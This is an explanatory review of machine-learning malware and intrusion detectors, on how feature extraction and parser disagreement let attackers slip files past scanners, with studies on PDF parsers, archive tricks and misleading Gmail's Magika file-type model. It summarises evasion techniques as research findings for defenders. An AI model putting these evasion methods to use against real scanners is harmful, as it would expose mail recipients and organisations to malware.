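# The assumption of ideal feature extraction in machine-learning security detectors, and what changes when attackers can shape the features

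## What does a learned detector see, and what does it take for granted?

Malware detectors, intrusion detection systems and phishing filters classify digital objects, such as programs, documents, network connections and web pages, as malicious or benign. For a long time the standard tool was the signature, a pattern that an analyst extracts from known malware and that antivirus software then looks for in new files. Signatures take a lot of labour, and malware authors can get around them by encrypting or repackaging the same program, as Li, Li and colleagues note in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020). They also cite a count by the security company Kaspersky of more than 33 million unique malicious files in 2020. Machine learning automates part of the work by fitting a statistical model to many files already labelled malicious or benign. The model can then flag files for which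 nobody has written a signature.

A learned detector needs numbers as input, so its designer has to write software that computes numerical values from files. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this step. The values are called features, and the software is called the feature extractor. The model learns about malware only from the features this software computes.

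### From file to verdict

Suppose someone emails an employee an attachment, invoice.pdf, and the company's mail server runs the file through a detector before delivering it.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes the four parts of a PDF file. The header gives the version of the format. The body holds objects such as pages, text, images and sometimes JavaScript code. The cross-reference table lists where each object begins in the file, and the trailer identifies the object where reading software should start. Keywords inside the objects indicate what they do. For example, one keyword marks JavaScript, and another marks an action that runs as soon as someone opens the document. Many harmless documents contain both, so no single keyword is enough to show that a file is malicious.

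The detector's feature extractor uses a parser to take invoice.pdf apart according to the rules of the PDF format and pick out the items of interest. The parser can do this statically, without opening the document, or the detector can open the document in a sandbox, a controlled machine for running suspicious files, and record what happens. Most PDF detectors work statically, because running a copy of Adobe Reader in a sandbox for every file takes too much computing. The extractor then turns the results into a fixed-length list of numbers, the feature vector. If the vector's five entries are the size in kilobytes and the numbers of pages, objects, JavaScript keywords and automatic actions, invoice.pdf becomes (48, 1, 11, 1, 1). Real vectors are longer. PDFRate, a PDF detector that researchers have repeatedly attacked and repaired, uses 202 features. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, records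 only whether each feature is present. For instance, it records a 1 if an app requests permission to send text messages and a 0 if it does not.

The classifier, which is the learned function, then scores the vector. During training, the learning algorithm adjusted the classifier on thousands of labeled vectors until it tended to give malicious ones high scores and benign ones low scores. It gives invoice.pdf a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the operator's threshold of 0.80, so the mail server blocks the file.

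| Step | Notation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | z | invoice.pdf |
| Feature vector | x = φ(z) | (48, 1, 11, 1, 1) |
| Score | g(φ(z)) | 0.91 |
| Threshold | τ | 0.80 |
| Verdict | malicious if g(φ(z)) ≥ τ | malicious |

Here φ (phi) is the feature extractor, g is the classifier, and the detector is the whole chain, including the threshold. Some detectors learn their features from a file's raw bytes instead of using a hand-written list. The notation still covers them, because *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines φ to include features that a model computes internally.

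The classifier receives φ(z) rather than z, so two files with the same feature vector get the same verdict, even if one is an invoice and the other installs a virus. No amount of training can separate them. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a paper on Android malware, says that the encoding "decides what the detector can actually see."

### Two ways of being wrong

A detector can miss a malicious file or flag a benign one, and the two errors need separate counts. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign PDFs, and the detector flags 960 of the malicious files and 20 of the benign ones. Its true-positive rate is 96% (960 of 1,000), and its false-positive rate is 0.2% (20 of 10,000).

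Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers the true-positive rate. With τ at 0.95 instead of 0.80, the same detector might flag 900 malicious files and only 2 benign ones, for a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Researchers therefore usually report the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead, because a detector that never flagged anything would still score about 91% on this test set.

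Even a low rate of false alarms matters. At a rate of 0.2%, a company that receives 100,000 benign documents a day would wrongly block 200 of them. In antivirus software the damage can be worse, since a false alarm about the wrong file can keep a computer from starting, as Agrawal, Stokes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robust Neural Malware Detection Models for Emulation Sequence Learning*. Operators therefore keep the threshold τ fairly high, so a malicious file can look somewhat suspicious and still pass, as long as it scores below τ.

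### Real objects and lists of numbers

The problem space is the set of all possible objects, and the feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors. The extractor maps each object to a feature vector, but there is usually no way to map a feature vector back to an object.

With images, the distinction hardly matters. The features are more or less the pixels, so changing the numbers changes the picture, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) treats the two spaces as interchangeable in that case. The distinction matters for programs and documents because many different files can share one vector, since extraction discards information, and many vectors correspond to no file. In an example from Tong and colleagues, adding an object to a PDF without changing anything else makes the file larger, so a vector with the extra object and a smaller size may describe a file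 that nobody could build. The rules of the platform also make some features depend on each other. *REPLICANT* (2026), another study of Android malware, notes that changing a 0 to a 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission to the app, while changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs to work.

Distance in feature space is also an unreliable guide to how much an attack's function has changed. An attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which moves the feature vector a long way but leaves the malicious function intact. Deleting a single JavaScript tag barely moves the vector but may disable the attack. Calculating how far x must shift to get under the threshold therefore doesn't necessarily measure the attacker's effort. Such a calculation is a feature-space attack, while a problem-space attack changes the real object and accepts whatever features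 result.

### Three parties handle the same file

The formula g(φ(z)) leaves out the software that the attack targets. The attacker builds invoice.pdf, and the extractor measures it. If the detector classifies it as benign, the employee double-clicks it and Adobe Reader opens it. The file can do harm only at that point, so whether it is malicious depends on what it does in Adobe Reader.

Different programmers usually write the feature extractor and the software the detector protects, so the two may interpret the same file differently, even when the format has a published standard. *Extract Me If You Can* (Carmony, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Adobe Reader deviates from the PDF specification so that it can open more files. A detector whose parser followed the specification exactly could therefore still read some files differently from Adobe Reader.

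The attacker's one firm constraint is that the file must work in the victim's software. The extractor imposes no comparable constraint. The attacker can choose any file size, number of pages and order of objects, as long as the attack still runs.

### The five assumptions of ideal extraction

A detector's designer can ignore all this if five conditions hold. In the rest of the discussion, "ideal extraction" means that all five hold. The first four concern the extractor, and the last concerns the people who make the objects.

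*Same reading* means that the extractor interprets the object as the victim's software does. For example, PDF readers skip objects that the file's cross-reference table does not list, so a parser that scans the file from top to bottom will count objects that Adobe Reader never processes. Researchers call such cases parser disagreement.

*Full view* means that whatever makes the object malicious leaves some trace in the features. Packing can break this assumption. It compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs, which hides part of the content from static extraction. The assumption can also fail when nobody hides anything, because the designer chose to measure something else. Maiorca and colleagues observe that features drawn only from JavaScript cannot represent an attack that uses an embedded file instead.

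The *same environment* assumption is that the extractor collects features from users' files and machines under the same conditions as it did in the laboratory during training. This assumption is demanding for detectors that watch programs run. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that the same program leaves different records in a sandbox and on an endpoint (a real user's computer). Some of the difference comes from peculiarities of the sandbox, which a classifier may learn as signs of malware.

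*Untouched pipeline* means that nobody can interfere with the extraction software or with the data on their way to the classifier. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) explicitly assumes that the core of the operating system and the monitoring software can be trusted and that the recorded data are free of tampering. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which looks for malicious code inside downloadable machine-learning models, explicitly excludes tampering by an attacker who has gained full control of the machine. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws a similar line in its classification of attacks on machine learning, leaving attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. *SHIELD* (2025), a design for detecting ransomware, instead assumes that the attacker already controls the operating system, and moves the measuring into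 a separate device on the path to the disk. The attacker must still be unable to physically access or reprogram that device, so the assumption remains but applies to a smaller piece of equipment.

*No evasion* is the assumption that people do not design objects with the detector in mind. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early paper to point out that almost all data-mining algorithms are designed as if the data did not change in response to what the data miner does. Its main example was spam, where simple statistical filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation.

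The five assumptions can fail separately or together. Agrawal and colleagues, whose detector learns from programs running in an emulator (software that imitates a computer), state several of them. They assume that the machine was not already infected and that the operating system and antivirus engine can be trusted, which is the assumption of an untouched pipeline. They also assume that malware does not recognise the emulator and become inactive. Malware that did so would break two assumptions, because its author has the detector in mind and its behaviour differs between laboratory and use. They further assume that malware behaves the same without an internet connection, which their laboratory did not provide. This assumption can fail even when the malware's author is not trying to evade the detector, because a program that cannot reach its control server may have nothing to do. They add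 that the system would need training and testing on data from connected machines before deployment.

### What a test score rests on

The 96% in the example was measured on one fixed set of files, using one copy of the extractor in one place. It applies to next month's mail only if next month's malicious files resemble that set. Statisticians express this as the condition that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution, which Li and colleagues call a strong assumption. An attacker who studies the detector violates this condition on purpose. The figure also requires the same extractor φ. If the extractor produces different numbers on a user's machine than in the laboratory, or somebody has altered its output, then the test measured a different detector from the one in service.

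Same reading and full view enter less obviously, because a test set can already contain files on which they fail. Suppose the parser overlooks the malicious script in 5 of the 1,000 malicious PDFs, and the detector misses all five. The test counts those misses, so the 96% is honest as far as it goes. Write e for the share of malicious files that the parser misreads in this way, and r for the true-positive rate on the rest. Then

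true-positive rate = (1 − e) × r

and with e = 0.005 and r = 0.965 the result is 0.96. The parser's fault costs half a percentage point, and few designers would spend a month fixing it. (If whoever labelled the files relied on a parser with the same gap, the five may even carry the label benign, and the test then records the misses as successes.)

The formula's weakness is that e depends on how often files that the parser misreads appeared in the collection. An attacker who discovers what sort of file the parser misreads can send only that sort. For that attacker's files, e is 1 and the true-positive rate is zero, even though the parser, classifier and threshold are the same. The false-positive rate does not change, so the people running the detector get no warning from it.

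The same line of faulty code can thus produce both accidental extraction errors and errors that an attacker causes deliberately, but their consequences differ completely. Damaged downloads, odd but harmless software and outdated parsers cause accidental errors at a rate that can be measured in a large enough sample. If that rate rises over the years, retraining on newer files may lower it. Dalvi and colleagues explain why this remedy does not carry over to deliberate errors. Learning methods for gradual change, or "concept drift", allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. Attackers change their files in response to the classifier, so a retrained classifier gives them reason to change their files again.

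Dalvi and colleagues model evasion as a game in which the adversary replaces a malicious instance x with A(x). The usual assumption that nobody evades means that A(x) = x for every x. Each change carries some loss for the adversary, who makes it only if the gain from getting through is larger. A spammer, for example, will not rewrite an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells the product. The defender can train a classifier to account for these changes. The adversary sets feature values directly and the classifier always receives them correctly, so the model drops the assumption of no evasion but still assumes that the feature extractor works correctly.

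## How common are these assumptions, and why are they made?

Researchers who study learned detectors rarely state that they assume ideal extraction, so finding out how common the assumption is requires reading their papers and noting what the experiments left out. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) did this in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. From ten years of papers at four leading security conferences, they selected 30 that made prominent use of machine learning. The topics included malware, network intrusions, online scams and flaws in source code.

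Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. If they were still unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers' ratings mostly agreed even before these discussions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

They looked for ten mistakes, which they call pitfalls. A shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* by Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), gives the share of the 30 papers in which each pitfall was present:

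| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will meet in use | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The authors test only in a laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figure hides the errors that matter | 33% |
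| Spurious correlations | The classifier learns accidental differences between the classes | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The authors compare their method with too few alternatives | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The authors do not consider attacks on the learning system | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the "malicious" and "benign" labels are wrong | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | The final settings depend on the test data | 10% |
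| Base-rate fallacy | The authors forget how rare attacks are when they interpret error rates | 10% |

Including papers in which a pitfall was only partly present raises the share with sampling bias to 90%, and the shares with lab-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models to more than 50% each. Every paper had at least three pitfalls.

Lab-only evaluation corresponds roughly to the assumption of the same environment, and an inappropriate threat model to the assumption of no evasion. The percentages are rough because the sample is small. For example, 17% is five of the 30 papers, which would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 34% even if the papers were a random sample, and Arp and colleagues acknowledge some bias in their selection. The papers' authors seem to accept the general picture, however. Of the 135 whom the team contacted, 49 replied, and 92% of them agreed that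 lab-only evaluation is frequent in security research.

None of the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues review is specifically about faulty extraction. They mention it briefly under threat models, warning that imprecise parsing may let an attacker hide malicious content. They therefore do not count how many papers assume the same reading or a full view.

One of their experiments does show that features can leave out information a detector needs. It tested VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. Before the network sees a piece of code, other software cuts it to 50 words and symbols and replaces the numbers with placeholders. The flaws in this test involved buffers, areas of memory that overflow if a program copies too much data into them. Cutting the code and hiding the numbers can remove the size of the buffer or of the data, and without that information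 nobody could tell whether the flaw is there. The network still found 81.8% of the flawed pieces at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, and a much simpler classifier found 96.3%. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network was relying on accidental regularities in the dataset, so a good test score doesn't establish that the features contain the information that matters.

They found something similar with Drebin, the Android malware detector. When they trained it on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The classifier had partly learned which store an app came from, as the web address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly suggested a benign app.

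Research on attacks has also rarely dealt with real files. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 concerned malware. Many of those considered only feature-space attacks.

### Near-perfect scores from different extractors

Dambra, Han and colleagues point out in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023) that many studies of Windows malware report almost perfect results but extract their features in different ways. Of the 24 earlier studies they list, eight used only static features, ten used only features recorded while the program ran, and six used both. The datasets ranged from about 1,000 files to 2.8 million. Similar scores may therefore represent quite different achievements.

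Dambra and colleagues applied the same extraction methods to 67,000 malicious programs from 670 malware families (groups of related programs) and 16,611 benign ones. A detector using static features caught about 96% of the malware, and one using dynamic features caught about 90%. On malware from families absent from the training data, the static detector caught only 81.5%, while the dynamic detector still caught 89.8%. Nobody had designed these files to beat the two detectors, so unfamiliar malware was enough to lower the static detector's rate.

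Their description of the dataset also shows how filtering can remove extraction failures from a result. They discarded 122 files because static extraction failed. For 95 of these, the disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, returned nothing, probably because the malware's author had obfuscated the code. Another 26 had corrupted headers, and one had no entry point. They also discarded programs that did nothing observable when run. After this filtering, the number of families with at least 100 samples fell from 780 to 670.

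Leaving out files that the feature extractor can't handle is a sensible way to compare classifiers, because a classifier can't classify a file without a feature vector. But the detection rates then apply only to the files that the extractor could handle. A company's mail server has to deliver or block every attachment, including the ones that crash its parser, and an attacker would be especially interested in those.

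### Why researchers make the assumptions

Convenience explains much of why researchers make these assumptions, because public datasets supply features that have already been extracted. EMBER, a malware dataset that Anderson and Roth released in 2018, provides feature vectors from about a million Windows programs but not the programs themselves. SOREL-20M provides features for about 20 million files. It also includes malicious programs, altered so that they can't run, but no benign ones. In network security, the widely used NSL-KDD dataset describes each connection by 41 ready-made features.

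These datasets let researchers compare classifiers on the same numerical data without redistributing commercial software or dangerous files. Sharing code is a less reliable way to make such comparisons possible. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites a team that spent more than eight person-years testing the code behind published papers on AI in security. The team could run only 46% of it, and only 20% of the tested code reproduced the published results.

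However, a dataset of vectors fixes the feature extractor φ in advance. A researcher who has only the vectors can't try a different parser or check whether the original one read a file correctly. They also can't modify a program and see which features change. They can therefore study only feature-space attacks.

Working with real malware is slow and risky. Dambra and colleagues collected samples on 82 days spread over about seven months. They ran each program for up to five minutes on an isolated network with its own internet line. At the full five minutes each, their 118,111 programs would take about 410 days on a single machine. They left out 64-bit programs because their sandbox could not run them. Malware can also harm other people if it escapes or attacks someone over the internet connection. Rossow and colleagues reviewed malware experiments in 2012, and according to the abstract on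 CPS-VO, an online research library, 71% of the articles described no safety precautions.

Statistical habit matters too, and the habit has a good reason behind it. If test files and future files are independent draws from the same distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the rate p̂ measured on n test files is likely to be from the true rate p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.043, the right-hand side is about 0.05. A true-positive rate measured on 1,000 malicious files is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 95%. A researcher with enough files can get this guarantee without a theory of malware.

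Evasion breaks that condition, and collecting more data doesn't restore it, because a dataset from 2018 can't contain files designed to beat a detector from 2023. Biggio (2024) makes the same point in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the work of Arp and colleagues, writing that researchers have to simulate evasion against the particular system they have built.

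Finally, people who train classifiers usually rely on extraction software that others wrote. Dambra and colleagues took their list of static features from an earlier paper, used the Capstone disassembler to read machine code, and adapted an existing tool to record what programs did. Few teams could build all of this themselves, and they would gain little by trying. But this makes a fault in the disassembler another project's responsibility, and researchers have no obvious place to report it in a paper about classifiers.

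### The case for simplifying first

Holding the extractor fixed is ordinary experimental practice because, when two classifiers receive the same vectors, any difference in their error rates must come from the classifiers. Testing under ideal conditions also rules out weak methods with little effort, since a method that can't separate malicious from benign vectors without interference is unlikely to do better against an attacker. Arp and colleagues accept controlled experiments as a legitimate way to study one aspect of a system and note that ethical limits sometimes leave simulation as the only option.

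There is also evidence that imperfect extraction often does little harm on average. At least 22% of the malware in Dambra and colleagues' main dataset used a known packer or a similar protection tool, and the team did not try to unpack it. If packing had hidden what the classifier needed, families with more packed samples should have been harder to detect, but the correlation was only 0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Common packers leave parts of a file unchanged, where the classifier could still find telltale byte sequences. Gaps in the recordings of running programs made it harder to tell which family a sample belonged to, but had no statistically significant effect on whether the detector recognised it as malware.

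These are averages over malware that was already in circulation, and Dambra and colleagues warn that someone could design a new protection tool to defeat static classifiers. The simplification is reasonable for choosing between classifiers, but it can't support a claim that the best one will protect anyone. Authors could avoid the confusion by stating what they left out. In the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, the text discussed only 22% of the pitfalls.

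### From spam filters to malware

Researchers began to openly drop the no-evasion assumption in work on spam. In 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference that one learning filter could defeat another by finding which extra words would get a spam message through. The same year, Dalvi and colleagues published their game between spammer and filter, in which the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume such knowledge and asked how an attacker could find out enough about a classifier to get past it. They gave efficient methods for doing this with linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each feature, and tested the methods on spam data.

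In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno and colleagues widened the subject by distinguishing attackers who corrupt the training data from those who only probe a finished classifier. They also separated attempts to get something harmful past the classifier from attempts to cause so many errors that the system becomes useless.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why so much research on learned detectors for network intrusion had led to so few systems in use. They named evasion as one reason, along with the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic, the shortage of good test data, and the difficulty of turning a report of unusual traffic into something a network operator can act on. An experiment by Arp and colleagues illustrates the problem with test data. Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet,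 caught 88.2% of the attack traffic in a simulated infection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A simple rule that only counted packets caught 99.6%, because the simulated attack was so conspicuous.

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues calculated how PDF malware could evade a classifier. They used the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which its score falls fastest, to choose which features an attacker should change. For PDFs they allowed only additions, because removing part of a file might break it.

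Feature-space attacks may have become the usual model partly because the research began with spam. A spam filter's features are largely the words in the message, and a spammer can add a word by typing it, so modeling the attacker as someone who edits the feature vector is fairly accurate. The model is much less accurate for programs and documents, whose features depend on one another. Biggio and colleagues still calculated their attack on the vector and assumed correct extraction.

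### Has practice improved?

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 do not show that practice has improved, although none of them repeats Arp and colleagues' count on newer papers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examines security research involving large language models, using a different list of nine pitfalls. All 72 papers it covers had at least one, according to the summary in *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in security. The papers discussed 15.7% of their likely pitfalls, compared with 22% in Arp and colleagues' review. Because the lists and topics differ, this doesn't establish that practice has become worse.

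*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still refers researchers to Arp and colleagues and to the 2012 guidelines of Rossow and colleagues before they design an experiment. *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (Auwal, 2026) lists inadequate testing against adversaries as one of five gaps between research and practical use, but it relies mainly on a single 2025 survey, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. The survey reports 99.6% accuracy on NSL-KDD, a dataset from 2009 that can't contain attempts to evade the classifiers researchers now test on it.

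## What if the detector and the victim's software read a file differently?

Some of the earliest evidence that a detector and the victim's software can read the same data differently comes from computer networks. Computers send data in small pieces called packets, which can arrive late, twice or out of order. Each packet carries a number for its place in the stream, which the receiving computer uses to put the data back together. A network intrusion detection system usually copies the packets as they pass and reassembles the data itself. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out that such a system has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, and that the packets alone don't contain enough information for this.

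If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver discards, the monitor's copy of the stream contains extra data, which can break up the pattern it is searching for. If the monitor discards a packet that the receiver accepts, the monitor's copy is missing part of the attack. A stricter monitor makes the first error less often and the second more often, so no level of strictness is safe in general.

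The monitor also has no single correct behaviour to copy. When two pieces of a packet overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and three other systems sometimes let later data overwrite it. A monitor protecting both kinds of computer would have to identify which kind each packet was going to. Even that might not be enough, because a computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept.

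Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products by sending a well-known attack on web servers across a network in up to 27 variations. All four detected the attack in its plain form, but none detected it when the packets arrived in fragments. Fragmentation is an ordinary feature of the internet protocol, and the target computer reassembled the packets without difficulty. The products searched for fixed patterns rather than learning from data, but the error occurred before classification, so a learned classifier would have received the same wrong data.

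### Files that scanners misread

An antivirus scanner on a mail server also has to predict how somebody else's computer will open a file. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, tested 36 scanners through VirusTotal, a website that runs each submitted file through many antivirus engines. They took five simple viruses that the scanners could already recognise and changed only the surrounding data that describe a file's type and layout, not the malicious code. They found 45 different ways to get an infected file past at least one scanner, and every scanner was vulnerable to several.

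Some of the 45 attacks exploited how scanners identify file types. Most formats have characteristic bytes at a known position. The scanner Jana and Shmatikov examined most closely compared each file with a list of these bytes and stopped at the first match. Some formats leave room for another format's characteristic bytes, so the scanner can misidentify the file and apply the wrong parser, or none, while the user's software opens the file normally.

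Other manipulations left the file's type clear but made its description of its own contents inconsistent. The most effective of these, in a common archive format, got past 35 of the 36 scanners. Archives in this format include a checksum, a number that lets software detect damage to the description. The program that unpacks the archive used the checksum, recovered from the damage, and produced a list of contents that included the virus. Most scanners ignored the checksum, didn't recover in the same way, and produced a list without the virus. Ignoring the checksum lets a scanner keep reading a damaged archive, which can still hold a virus, but it doesn't necessarily make the scanner safer.

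An attacker can find such errors without a scanner's source code. A simple program that varied the descriptive data one item at a time found parsing errors in 21 of the scanners. Three of the manipulations also got past Gmail's scanner, even though Jana and Shmatikov did not know which product Gmail was using.

### What Adobe Reader finds in a PDF

These tests show that scanners can misread files, but not how often they misread malware already in circulation. Measuring that requires a correct reading for comparison. Carmony and colleagues obtained one for PDFs by modifying Adobe Reader. They focused on JavaScript because almost all the malicious PDFs in their collection contained it.

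Adobe does not publish Reader's source code, and the main component of version 11.0.08 contains 133,835 functions, so the team first had to find where the program runs JavaScript, finishes opening a document, and reports an error. They opened sample PDFs while a monitoring tool recorded which instructions Reader executed and which parts of memory it used. They found where Reader runs JavaScript by searching these records for the text of scripts they knew were in the samples. To find where it finishes opening a document, they looked for code that ran exactly once for every readable file and never for a rejected one. To find where it reports an error, they looked for code that ran for rejected files but not for readable ones. They then modified Reader to log each script and stop once it had opened the document or failed.

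The team ran this reference extractor and four existing tools on 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal. Reader 11.0.08 executed JavaScript from 4,704 of them. The team counted 1,443 of these as malicious, because at least 15 antivirus engines had flagged them, and the other 3,261 as benign. The existing tools often found no JavaScript in these files:

| Existing tool | Benign files missed (of 3,261) | Malicious files missed (of 1,443) |
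|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 6 (0.2%) | 429 (29.7%) |
| jsunpack-n | 140 (4.3%) | 11 (0.8%) |
| Origami | 80 (2.5%) | 434 (30.1%) |
| PDFiD | 377 (11.6%) | 423 (29.3%) |

On average the tools missed the JavaScript in 22.47% of the malicious files, but jsunpack-n did far better than the others. Its programmers had apparently dealt with many of the tricks in use at the time. (It did extract the wrong code from another 16 malicious files.)

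The most revealing figures are for libpdfjs, which failed about 160 times as often on malicious files as on benign ones. Attackers may not have intended every failure, since an attack may need an unusual PDF feature for some other reason. But when Carmony and colleagues examined the malicious files, they found many that appeared designed to confuse parsers.

Some of the failures were programming errors, and others came from programmers misunderstanding the PDF specification or implementing only part of it. In a few cases the specification was vague, and the tool's programmers had interpreted it differently from Adobe's. Versions of Adobe Reader also differed from each other. Version 11.0.08 ran JavaScript from 328 files where version 9.5.0 ran none, and only the older version ran JavaScript from another 21. These differences arose mostly because Adobe had added some features and removed others.

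One of the tools, libpdfjs, supplies the features for PJScan, a learned detector that classifies PDFs by their JavaScript. PJScan originally caught 68.34% of 1,453 malicious PDFs. When the team replaced libpdfjs with the extractor based on Reader 9.5.0 and retrained the classifier, PJScan caught 96.04%, and with the extractor based on version 11.0.08 it caught 94.02%. The false-positive rate rose from 0.18% to 0.32% with the older version and to 0.20% with the newer one.

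Nearly all of the improvement in detection from 68% to 96% came from better extraction. libpdfjs had found JavaScript in only 1,021 of the 1,453 files, and PJScan can't classify a file without JavaScript, so even a perfect classifier would have caught only 70.3% of them. PJScan caught about 993 files, or 97% of those 1,021. The extractor based on Reader 9.5.0 found JavaScript in 1,429 of 1,441 files, and PJScan again caught about 97% of those. Someone who saw only the 68% might reasonably have tried to improve the classifier, which was already working well.

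The three detection rates come from slightly different sets of files, because the team left out PDFs that the relevant version of Reader could not open. This removed 12 malicious files for version 9.5.0 and 432 for version 11.0.08, which rejects many files that exploit flaws Adobe had since fixed. Leaving them out also made the training data more uniform, which may have helped the classifier a little.

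Carmony and colleagues then tried to defeat parsers on purpose. They started with a working malicious PDF that 30 of 55 scanners flagged, then added layers of encoding and encryption that Reader supported but many other parsers handled badly. After each change, they checked that the attack still worked. The final version got past all 57 scanners that returned a result.

The same file had less effect on PDFRate, which measures a document's structure rather than its JavaScript. One of PDFRate's models lowered its score only from 86.4% to 70%, but the score fell to 7.8% when the team put the disguised attack inside an ordinary tax form. This second attack combined a parsing failure with features that PDFRate had measured correctly.

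### From a rare error to a certain one

The earlier formula for parsing errors treated every misread file as missed. Suppose instead that the detector still catches 1% of malicious files when extraction fails, and 95% when it works. If extraction fails on a share q of malicious files, the overall detection rate is

(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 0.01

The detector catches 94.7% when failures are only accidental (q = 0.003), but 1% when every attacker causes the failure (q = 1).

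Some attackers will know the trick and others won't, so many cases fall in between. If a fraction *a* of malicious files comes from attackers who always cause the failure, and the rest fail by accident as before, then *q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.003.

| Share of files from attackers who cause the failure | q | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 0.103 | 85.3% |
| 50% | 0.502 | 47.9% |
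| 100% | 1 | 1% |

PJScan with its original parser is a real intermediate case. Its q was about 0.3 on the malicious PDFs that Carmony and colleagues collected, but a designer estimating q from benign files would have expected about 0.002.

A better classifier makes no difference in the last row of the table, where attackers always cause the failure. Even if the detection rate on readable files rises from 95% to 99%, the detector still catches 1% of these attackers' files. Repairing the parser does help, but a repair removes one kind of misreading, and an attacker needs only one that remains. Fixing the most common errors first makes sense for accidental failures, but an attacker can do just as much damage with a parsing error that has never occurred in ordinary mail.

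### When a learned model chooses the parser

A detector may also use machine learning to identify a file's type before parsing it. Gmail does this with Magika, a neural network that Google trained to recognise 113 file types. Gmail first checks attachments against known malware, then uses Magika and some simpler rules to route each file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Like the raw-byte malware classifiers that some researchers have proposed, Magika works directly on bytes, but it reads only 1,536 of them, taken from the beginning, middle and end of each file.

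Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied what happens when an attacker gets a file sent to the wrong scanner. Google had published an identical copy of Magika as used in Gmail, so the team could calculate which bytes most affected its decision. They changed only bytes that the user's software ignores, such as comments. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and allowing more changes raised this to 100%.

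These figures are for misleading Magika, and a misrouted file does not necessarily get through Gmail. Gmail also uses file names, and apparently sends any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's output is. With Google's permission, the team tested the whole system with a single malicious PDF, after removing the extension from its name. Gmail delivered it to a second account that the team controlled, and it still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu Linux. Other computers might not open it as a PDF without the extension, and one success doesn't establish a rate for Gmail as a whole.

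The team then looked for a defence. One option was for Google to retrain Magika and keep the new version secret, which reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from about 90% to 35%. But an attacker could reverse most of that reduction by training several imitations of Magika and looking for changes that misled all of them. Adding manipulated files to the training data made Magika less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when Magika was trained to withstand ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it was trained to withstand 15.

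The defence that Google eventually deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the neural network. It uses only one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten, because more rounds made ordinary files too hard to classify. An attacker who had trained 512 imitations of the network with other keys succeeded against this defence only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes.

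The fall from 90% to 20% is partly because the first attacker had an exact copy of the model, while the second lacked the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with full access to the defended model could still mislead it. They also point out that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, since an attacker can freely set more than a thousand bytes in most common formats. The defence makes Magika harder to mislead, but Magika can still identify a file as one type when the recipient's computer opens it as another.

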